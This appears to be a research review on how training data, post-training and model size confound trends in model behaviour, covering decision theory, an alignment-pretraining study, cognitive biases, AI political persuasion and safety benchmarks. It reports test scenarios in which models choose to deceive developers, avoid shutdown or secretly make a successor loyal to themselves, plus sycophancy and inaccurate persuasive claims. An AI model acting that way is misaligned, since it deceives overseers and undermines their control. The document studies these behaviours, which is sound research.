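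Whether more pretraining text would favour EDT depends on its source. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, two-boxing was the most popular answer, at about 39%. More academic philosophy might therefore push a model towards CDT, while more LessWrong text would probably push it the other way. Some readers of the Claude analysis suspect that Anthropic has been training on more LessWrong text, and that other developers' models then acquire the attitude through distillation from Claude. This is possible, but they offered no data on these companies' training text.

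Post-training can change the attitude score. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model each decide whether to give up one point so that the other copy gets two. EDT recommends cooperating, because a copy that cooperates has evidence that its twin will too. CDT recommends defecting, because neither copy's choice affects the other's.

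The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt and graded each one by its average payoff against the other 15. If k of n answers cooperate, the grades are

cooperator: −1 + 2(k − 1)/(n − 1)

defector: 2k/(n − 1)

A defector scores about 1.13 points more than a cooperator in every mixed group of 16 answers. Reinforcement learning therefore favours defection, even though each answer earns one point if all cooperate and nothing if all defect.

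After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. The model's size and pretraining were unchanged, so the shift came from post-training. The experimenters designed the environment to make the effect easy to produce, and they do not know how large it would be in ordinary training.

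Kimi moved in the opposite direction to the Claude trend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that rewards tend to reinforce defection in such situations. It adds that a model trained this way need not endorse CDT in a philosophical discussion, where it might expect a reward for endorsing EDT. If Anthropic's reinforcement learning did push towards CDT, some other influence on newer Claude models must have outweighed it.

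### Changing the text at a fixed model size

Unlike these studies, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varies the pretraining data. It also uses a different marker, the rate at which a model chooses a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. It compares 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

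The team trained the unfiltered model on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The team trained two further models on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news articles, research papers and stories. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose the aligned action for one model and the misaligned action for the other.

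The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. For instance, a model designing its successor had to choose between making it loyal to its developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios in the article questions, which here include those from podcasts. The textbook questions tested whether any effect extended to other scenarios. The base models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

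| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Added aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had a very large effect, which carried over to scenarios the examples did not cover. The effect of the misaligned examples is much less convincing. The team averaged each model's choices over both orders of the options, so a model with no preference would score 50%. The increase from 45% to 51% may therefore reflect indifference rather than a preference for misaligned actions. There was also no increase on the textbook questions.

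Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds. Their error bars therefore show how results vary with the wording of the prompt, but not how much they would vary between models trained on the same text. Chance variation between training runs could plausibly explain a six-point increase, but it is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop.

The filtered model gives further evidence that training text affects behaviour, but it does not isolate the influence of negative stories. The blocklist also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, and because of the replacement documents, the model was trained on some other text more than once.

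### What survived post-training

The team then gave all four models the same supervised finetuning and preference training. When prompted to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model whose pretraining text included aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The effect of the pretraining text therefore persisted through 2.15 million training conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, so more extensive or better-targeted training might have reduced the gap.

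The model trained on misaligned examples became less misaligned than the unfiltered one, reversing their order on the article questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training, as Li and colleagues found in 2025. A researcher who knows only how text changes a base model therefore cannot be sure of even the direction of its effect on the finished assistant.

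The timing of the text also matters. In another comparison, the team added about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents only in the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training. This late insertion changed the base models more than spreading ten times as many tokens over the whole of training. After post-training, the model trained on aligned examples throughout chose misaligned actions in 13.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the last 1%. The share of a kind of text in the pretraining mix therefore does not fully measure its influence.

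Training on the aligned examples slightly lowered capability. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49 on seven benchmarks, and the model trained on aligned examples throughout averaged 0.45. Their misalignment rates were 34% and 9%, so someone who plotted the two without knowing their training data would see misalignment rise with capability, even though the researchers had created the difference in misalignment by changing the training text.

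### From the experiments to Claude

Pretraining text could explain the Claude trend only if text influences decision-theoretic attitudes and more capable Claude models were trained on more of the text that favours EDT or FDT. These are the two conditions for bias in the omitted-variable formula. *Alignment Pretraining* shows that text can change a related marker at a fixed model size, which makes the first condition plausible. But its training text was unusually concentrated, with about 2,800 documents written for each article question, and ordinary forum posts about Newcomb's problem may have a much smaller effect.

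There is no comparable evidence for the second condition. Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, other datasets and model-generated text, so outsiders cannot tell from this description how much writing on decision theory each release was trained on. Training otherwise identical models on different amounts of writing about Newcomb's problem would show whether such text affects this attitude. To learn whether it caused the trend in Claude, a researcher would also need to know how the text changed between releases.

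## Cognitive biases: separating pretraining from finetuning

Pretraining a model several times on different text, as Tice and colleagues did, is expensive. A cheaper way to look for the source of a behaviour is to change only the finetuning of existing base models. Itay Itzhak and colleagues did this for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from consistent or logical judgement that psychologists first documented in people.

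### Measuring the certainty effect

One such bias is the certainty effect, the tendency to prefer a sure gain to a risky one with a higher expected value. Researchers test for this bias by giving a model two versions of a choice. In the control version, option A is a 20% chance of $4,000 and option B is a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, A is an 80% chance of $4,000 and B is $3,000 for certain.

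Option A has the higher expected value in both versions ($800 against $750, and $3,200 against $3,000). A cautious person might still reasonably choose B both times. What expected utility theory rules out is choosing A in the control and B in the treatment. Let u be the value a person places on a sum of money, with u(0) = 0. Preferring A in the control means that

0.20 · u(4,000) > 0.25 · u(3,000)

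Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.80 · u(4,000) > u(3,000), which is a preference for A in the treatment.

The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chooses B, minus the share of control prompts on which it does. A model that chooses B 90% of the time in the treatment and 70% in the control scores 0.20. The score runs from −1 to 1, and positive values match the human bias. A score of zero may mean the model chooses consistently, but a model that always picks the last option also scores zero if the researchers vary the order of the options.

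### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with finetuned versions on the certainty effect and belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The belief-bias scores below are for valid arguments.

| Base model → finetuned model | Certainty effect | Belief bias |
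|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci → text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 |

All six scores rose, although the increase in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Among the GPT-3 models, those that judged arguments more accurately were also more biased, but GPT-4 was more accurate than text-davinci-003 and showed less belief bias. Size had no consistent effect. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was more biased than the 3-billion-parameter version on three of five scores and less biased on the other two.

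The results left two explanations open. Finetuning may create the biases, for instance because the example answers contain human errors of judgement, or the base model may already have absorbed them from human writing, and finetuning may reveal them by teaching the model to answer questions. In a related test, davinci chose the last option almost every time, so its low scores there are poor evidence that it was unbiased.

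Results from Mistral 7B give some support to the second explanation. When Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated choices in the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the finetuned version's. But the other base models' scores stayed close to their earlier values.

Post-training does not always strengthen biases. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Comparing more post-trained models would not show where the biases come from. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for example, selects eight instruction-tuned models to cover a range of capability, pretraining and alignment methods, but these three factors vary together.

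### Exchanging the finetuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) introduced cross-tuning to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning on cognitive biases. They took two base models, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and finetuned each separately on OLMo's instruction dataset, Tulu-2, and T5's, Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, while Flan collects more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 12 models.

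The original finetuned versions of OLMo and T5 had scores of opposite sign on belief bias (−0.32 and 0.50) and on the certainty effect (−0.13 and 0.17). For these biases, the two hypotheses predict different results for the exchanged combinations.

| | Finetuned on Tulu-2 | Finetuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-7B** | Negative under both hypotheses | Negative if pretraining decides, positive if finetuning data decide |
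| **T5-11B** | Positive if pretraining decides, negative if finetuning data decide | Positive under both hypotheses |

The team measured 32 biases, 30 of them from a benchmark with 1,000 test cases per bias. The scores for four of the biases, averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
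| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and the framing effect depend on the base model and hardly at all on the finetuning data. In the framing effect, a choice changes with the wording, as when "90% survival" sounds better than "10% mortality". The certainty effect shows the same pattern less clearly. Loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains, depends on the finetuning data instead.

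To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model as a point with 32 coordinates, one for each bias score. They then asked whether the points group more tightly by base model or by finetuning data. One of their measures, the silhouette score, uses a model's average distance a to the others in its own group and its average distance b to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

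The silhouette score, averaged over the models, was 0.104 when they were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by finetuning data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that looked for two groups without labels also reached 0.104. With scores for each scenario instead of one average per bias, the silhouette score was 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for finetuning data, both better than chance.

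The base model therefore matters more than the choice between these two datasets. But the silhouette score is only 0.104 out of a maximum of 1, so the groups overlap heavily. Much of the overlap comes from the random seeds.

### Variation between random seeds

In these experiments, the seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the newly added parameters. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different biases. The three T5 models finetuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, although all three had an accuracy of 51% on MMLU. Someone who saw only one of these models could conclude that the recipe produces a strong in-group bias or none at all, depending on which one they saw.

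The standard deviation between seeds, averaged over the 32 biases, is between about 0.08 and 0.13 for each of the four combinations. If a bias has a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two models with the same underlying tendency has a standard deviation of

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14

so gaps of 0.2 between single models will be common even if neither capability nor training data has any effect. Accuracy on MMLU as a whole varied by only about 0.01. Part of that stability comes from averaging over many questions, because accuracy on separate MMLU subject groups varied almost as much as the biases did.

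The published scores also allow a rough split of the variation among the 12 models. For each bias, the score of a model can be written as

score = average + base model + finetuning data + interaction + seed

where the interaction is the part of the data's effect that depends on the base model. An analysis of variance summed over the 32 biases attributes about 20% of the variation to the base model, 13% to the finetuning data, 11% to the interaction and 56% to the seed. If only chance were at work, each of the first three would still get about 9%. The base model has roughly twice its chance share, and the finetuning data only slightly more than theirs.

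Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their data support the claim that pretraining matters more than the finetuning data, but neither factor accounts for most of the variation between individual models. They recommend averaging over seeds, which helps, but three runs are few when one can differ from the others by 0.7.

### What cross-tuning leaves open

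All 12 models had some instruction tuning. If every reasonable instruction dataset produced the same bias, all the models would have it, and it would appear in the average term of the equation. It would not make models with the same finetuning data more similar to each other than to the rest. Cross-tuning can therefore show that the choice of dataset matters little, but not that finetuning itself creates no bias.

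Comparisons of base and finetuned models suggest that finetuning often makes models more susceptible to misleading cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* covers five model families and seven kinds of cue, such as irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. In four families, for every 100 questions on which the finetuned model switched from a correct answer to the suggested wrong one, the base model did so on at most four. Supervised finetuning alone raised OLMo 2's rate of switching, on questions it could otherwise answer, from 5.3% to 57.7%.

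The same study looked for a hidden bias in the base models by using linear probes to predict, from a base model's activations, which prompts would mislead its finetuned version. In these four families, including the cue in the prompt raised the probes' AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 compared with the same questions without it. This counts against the idea that finetuning merely exposes a fully formed bias. But a base model could still influence which biases finetuning produces, even if its activations contain little trace of them beforehand.

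The fifth family, Qwen 2.5, is an exception. Its base model followed cues even more often than the finetuned version. This may be because Alibaba had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. If so, pretraining and post-training are not cleanly separate sources of bias in newer models.

T5 and OLMo differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, so cross-tuning cannot show which of these differences caused their biases to differ. Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern in six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with silhouette scores of 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by finetuning data. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are the same size and have more similar architectures than T5 and OLMo, which makes architecture a less likely explanation, but their pretraining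 still differs in several ways.

Chance in pretraining may also matter. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares models pretrained with different random seeds, which set both the starting parameters and the order of the data. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well the models generalised after finetuning. Generalisation is not a cognitive bias, so the figure does not apply directly to biases. Still, with only one pretraining run of each base model, cross-tuning cannot separate the effect of a pretraining recipe from chance variation in that run.

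The finetuning was also lighter than usual. To save computation, the team trained a limited set of added parameters and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples, so the results may understate the influence of the finetuning data. When the team repeated T5's original recipe with this lighter finetuning, belief bias averaged 0.10, compared with 0.50 in the original Flan-T5. The six models from other groups were fully finetuned, which reduces this concern, but they are a small sample.

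OLMo-7B and T5-11B are old and weak by current standards. Before finetuning, their MMLU scores were near the 25% expected from guessing. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes a model's behaviour more sensitive to the choice of finetuning dataset, so the balance between pretraining and finetuning may be different in newer models. The experiment also included no preference training or reinforcement learning, which now make up much of post-training.

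### The same finetuning data at three sizes

Cross-tuning changes the finetuning data while each base model stays the same. *Chunky Post-Training* instead compares three sizes of Tülu 3, spanning a roughly fiftyfold range, that were finetuned on the same data. All three models had the habits with Python requests and with Malay or Indonesian, and all three had also learned to use a particular format for mathematical solutions when the question included a character's backstory.

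Comparing the three sizes cannot prove that the finetuning data caused the habits, because all the models also start from Llama 3.1. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase found in 93% of the finetuning answers to such problems. To test whether the data was responsible, the researchers removed the phrase from those answers. The model trained on the edited answers never used it.

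A similar experiment examined a habit closer to a bias in judgement. About 250 of Tülu 3's finetuning examples teach it to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to reject true claims too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples, or adding questions with true claims and correct answers, made the error less common.

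These results are consistent with the cross-tuning study. A stock phrase or a reaction to one form of question can come from a narrow pattern in the finetuning data, while a general tendency such as the framing effect may depend more on pretraining. A habit that comes from finetuning data may look stable to a forecaster because it appears in every size of a model family, but it may disappear when the developer changes that data. Later training also makes the habit's strength harder to predict. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

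Such habits can also change the capability score. Tülu 3's finetuning data include information-extraction tasks with a distinctive layout and very short answers. When the team used that layout for logic questions, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Alibaba's Qwen2-7B hardly changed. Finetuning data can therefore confound a trend between behaviour and capability when a test's layout resembles the layout of those data.

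## Political persuasion: model size against developer post-training

Cross-tuning varies the finetuning data to see whether a behaviour changes. A researcher can instead give base models of many sizes the same finetuning data, so that differences in post-training cannot produce a trend with size. Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and his colleagues did this to test whether larger models are better at changing people's political opinions.

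### The same chat tuning at many sizes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. In the main conditions, each participant discussed a political position with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it. The 707 positions covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is their average final rating minus that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

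The study measures model size by training compute, which ranges from about 7 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3. It divides the models into two groups. The chat-tuned group consists of open base models from Qwen 1.5 (seven sizes) and Llama 3 and 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). The team finetuned all of them on the same 100,000 general conversations from the Ultrachat dataset, which does not specifically teach persuasion. The developer post-trained group consists of two Qwen 1.5 chat models, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, all as their developers released them.

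For each group, and for both together, the team fitted

effect = α_s + β · log₁₀(compute)

where α_s is a separate intercept for each experiment and β is the gain from ten times as much compute. The table compares these gains with those from other changes.

| Change | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Tenfold compute, chat-tuned models | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
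| Tenfold compute, developer post-trained models | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | |
| Reward model, chat-tuned models | 2.32 | |
| Reward model, developer post-trained models | 0.63 | |
| Finetuning on persuasive conversations, chat-tuned models | 0.26 (not significant) | |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

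Persuasiveness rises clearly with compute among the chat-tuned models, and differences in post-training data cannot explain the rise. There is no reliable rise among the developer post-trained models. The two slopes differ by 1.39 points, with an interval of 0.11 to 2.72, so the difference is probably real but could be small. The team preregistered the pooled analysis (committed to it before collecting the data) but not the separate slopes.

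The omitted-variable formula gives one possible explanation for the gap. If compute had the same effect in both groups, differences in developers' post-training must have lowered the second slope by about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. The developers of the largest models would then have used post-training less favourable to persuasion, which would have hidden a trend.

There are two other possible explanations. Compute may add less at the top of the range, where most of the developer post-trained models are. The compute figures may also be wrong, because OpenAI and xAI do not publish them. The estimate for GPT-4.5, for instance, relies on industry insiders' remarks that it used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Random errors in compute estimates tend to flatten the slope, and with only seven models, one bad estimate could change it a lot.

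### What identical tuning leaves uncontrolled

Tuning all the models identically removes the bias from post-training, but differences in pretraining data can still bias the slope of persuasion against model size. Different companies chose the data, and the Qwen 1.5 models were trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for the Llama models.

Among the chat-tuned models, the Qwen and Llama families also overlap very little in compute. All the models below 7 × 10²³ operations are Qwen, and all those above 1.3 × 10²⁴ are Llama. The regression has an intercept for each experiment but not for each family, so if Llama's pretraining text makes models more persuasive at any size, part of the 1.83 points is due to the text rather than to compute.

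The same sample can be used to check this. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 32B used almost the same compute (7.2 and 7.7 × 10²³ operations), so the difference between their effects would roughly estimate the gap between the families. Fitting a separate slope to the seven Qwen sizes would be a better check, though those models were not all trained on the same number of tokens.

The slope of 1.83 points also comes from models tuned on Ultrachat, and another recipe might give a different slope. Larger base models may learn more from the same 100,000 conversations, in which case the slope combines the effect of scale in pretraining with differences in how well models of each size respond to this tuning. De Marez and colleagues found that size mattered much more for sycophancy after instruction tuning, so a slope measured after one kind of post-training may not hold after another.

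### Changing post-training and prompts

The two versions of GPT-4o give the most striking evidence for the influence of post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, and it also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 to 1.83 points, a developer would need roughly 80 to 160 times as much compute to gain 3.50 points from scale.

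Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to post-training. They are probably right, but OpenAI has not published enough to rule out other changes, such as further pretraining. The comparison also covers only one developer's update, so it shows that a difference this large is possible but not whether it is typical.

The team also trained for persuasion directly, which gives better evidence because the base models stayed the same. They finetuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. This reward model chose the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. Selecting replies this way increased the persuasive effect of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 models by 2.32 points, from an average of 7.3. Finetuning the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most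 persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

The reward model raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The University of Oxford (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". This somewhat overstates the result, because the gain came from a finetuned GPT-4o that selected the small model's replies, while finetuning the small model itself had very little effect. The complete system was therefore not small, and the result does not establish that post-training can replace scale altogether. A reward model built from a small open model would test whether it can.

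Prompts mattered about as much as the reward model. The team randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation, including a basic one that told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts based on moral values, or on listening to the participant's views before arguing, did worse than the basic one. Because prompts were assigned at random, they cannot confound the trend with size, but they could in ordinary use if the organisations that pay for the largest models also write better prompts.

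The accuracy of the models' claims followed a similar pattern to persuasion. Larger chat-tuned models made a higher share of accurate claims. Among developer post-trained models, size predicted accuracy poorly. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in one experiment were inaccurate, about the same as for the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Inaccuracy was probably a side effect of the persuasion and not its source, since telling the largest Llama to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

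### Task completion as a mediator

An earlier experiment by the same group may explain how size makes a model more persuasive. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of ten policies, most after reading a single message of about 200 words. Of the 24 models that wrote the messages, 22 were open models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, all finetuned on the same 10,000 examples. The other two were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

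Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. The trend remained when each model family had its own intercept, so differences between families are a less likely explanation. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.83 points for conversations, because they are based on parameters instead of compute and come from different people, policies and models.

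The team then looked for features of the messages that might explain the trend. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The only significant predictor was a task-completion score from 0 to 3, with one point each for mostly correct language, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers rated 200 messages by hand. GPT-4 scored the full set and agreed with the settled human ratings 96% of the time. Larger models scored higher on task completion. When the regression included this score, the size coefficient shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

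Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, reported that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared". The published paper says only that the association diminished. A coefficient that is no longer statistically significant may still be above zero, so size may still have a smaller effect that does not depend on task completion.

Even if the coefficient had fallen to exactly zero, size could still have caused the gain. Let L be the base-10 logarithm of a model's parameters, T its task-completion score and M its persuasive effect:

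T = a₀ + a₁L

M = b₀ + b₁L + b₂T

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

total effect of size = b₁ + a₁b₂

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through task completion, T. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in parameters raises T by 0.4, that each point of T adds 7 points of persuasion, and that the direct effect is 0.1 points. The total effect is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 7 = 2.9 points, but a regression that controls for T would estimate only the direct effect of 0.1. A developer who took 0.1 as the total effect of size would expect almost no gain from a model ten times larger, when the gain would be 2.9 points.

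The mediator does change the forecast, because T cannot exceed 3. Once a model writes clearly and argues for the right side every time, a larger model cannot raise T, so the next tenfold increase in size adds only the direct effect of 0.1. The two leading models in the experiment already had perfect scores. The best-fitting curve also flattened towards the top, implying that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, compared with 2.9 points on the original trend.

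The 22 open models received identical tuning, which rules out post-training as a confounder among them. It does not prove that task completion is the mediator, because the researchers did not assign task-completion scores at random, and another property of the models may raise both the scores and persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues say that readers should treat the inference as tentative, and they did not preregister the analysis.

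In conversations, the mediator may instead be the number of fact-checkable claims. In the UK experiments, this number explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions, and 75% among developer post-trained models. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. A long conversation has room for dozens of claims, compared with only a few in a 200-word message, which could be why persuasion in conversation was still rising with compute among the chat-tuned models.

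The number of claims does not seem to fully explain persuasiveness, though. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the chat-tuned models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. Unless they were unusually effective, most of the gain came from something else about the replies it selected.

### AI against expert persuaders

Recent models persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), participants in 18,978 conversations weren't told whether they were talking with an AI model or a human. The models shifted opinions by 13.9 points on average across the first two experiments. Elite competitive debaters shifted them by 6.0 points less, and by 4.1 points less after coaching that included practice against the AI.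 In a third experiment, professional canvassers shifted opinions by 5.9 points less than the AI. In a fourth, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

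These results provide very little evidence about whether size or post-training made the models so persuasive. The study used six models from four developers, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not deliberately vary either factor. A forecaster also can't treat the difference between the study's 13.9 points and the 2025 figures as a trend, because the new study used only ten policies and gave every model the prompt to supply information.

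In one experiment bearing on the mechanism, the team slowed the models' replies to about 92 seconds and shortened them to about 55 words, to match the debaters. The average number of claims fell from about 37 to 12, and the models became 4.2 points less persuasive, which put them level with the coached debaters. Because participants were randomly assigned to the limited or unlimited version of the same models, differences in training cannot explain the drop. However, the limits changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, and participants felt less understood, so the experiment does not isolate claims as the cause. It also does not explain why some models make more claims than others. Applying the same limits to chat-tuned models of different sizes would show whether larger models persuade better only because they can deliver more information in the same conversation.

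## Truthfulness and safety benchmarks that track general capability

In the single-message persuasion experiment, larger models seemed to persuade better mostly because they were more likely to complete the task at all. Truthfulness tests can have a related problem. If such a test partly measures knowledge, its scores will rise with capability scores even if models become no more honest. Holding architecture, data and post-training fixed would not remove this overlap, because the test itself partly measures capability.

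### TruthfulQA and its reversal

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions test whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Larger models of that time scored worse. The usual explanation is that they were better at predicting what people write, including misconceptions that smaller models had not learned.

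The 2021 trend later reversed, and scores rose with size among still larger models, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark*. Size may not be the reason for the reversal, because later models also had more training text and different post-training, and some may have seen the published questions. Post-training probably doesn't fully explain it, since scores also rise with capability among later base models.

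### Correlating safety benchmarks with a capability score

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined dozens of safety benchmarks for overlap with general capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They began with a table that has one row per model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of mathematics. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and, like Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, used the first principal component as the capability score. If B_ij is the rescaled result of model i on benchmark j, and v_j is the weight of that benchmark in the component, the score is

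C_i = Σ_j B_ij · v_j

This component accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The team calculated the rank correlation between C and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher means safer, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675 in the chat models.

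| Benchmark | A high score means | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choosing the truth over a misconception | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safety training | −0.31 | −0.79 |
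| Sycophancy | Not siding with the user | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half the safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. WMDP is the simplest case in the table because it is a knowledge test with the score reversed.

The sycophancy questions come from Perez and colleagues, and the correlation is almost the same with and without post-training. This agrees better with Anthropic's and Google's results than with the flat trend in OpenAI's base models. But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. A rise from 50% to 54% agreement with users could produce the same −0.66 as a rise from 50% to 95%, so OpenAI's results may not conflict with this correlation.

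The jailbreak results differ much more between base and chat models. Base models have not been trained to refuse, so greater capability mostly makes them better at producing harmful answers. Chat models have had refusal training, which varies between developers and probably weakens the correlation with capability. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, the correlation even changes sign between base and chat models. The two samples contain mostly the same model lines, so post-training is the most likely reason for these differences. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a benchmark's correlation with capability will hold for models with different training.

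### What a high correlation can mean

Ren and colleagues take a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark measures capability instead of a separate safety property. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a truthfulness score M combines knowledge K and honesty H, which are uncorrelated and have the same variance:

M = wK + (1 − w)H

If the capability score measures K perfectly, its correlation with M is

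w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

With w = 0.6, the correlation is 0.83, about the same as for multiple-choice TruthfulQA. A forecaster could predict the next model's M quite accurately without learning anything about the model's honesty.

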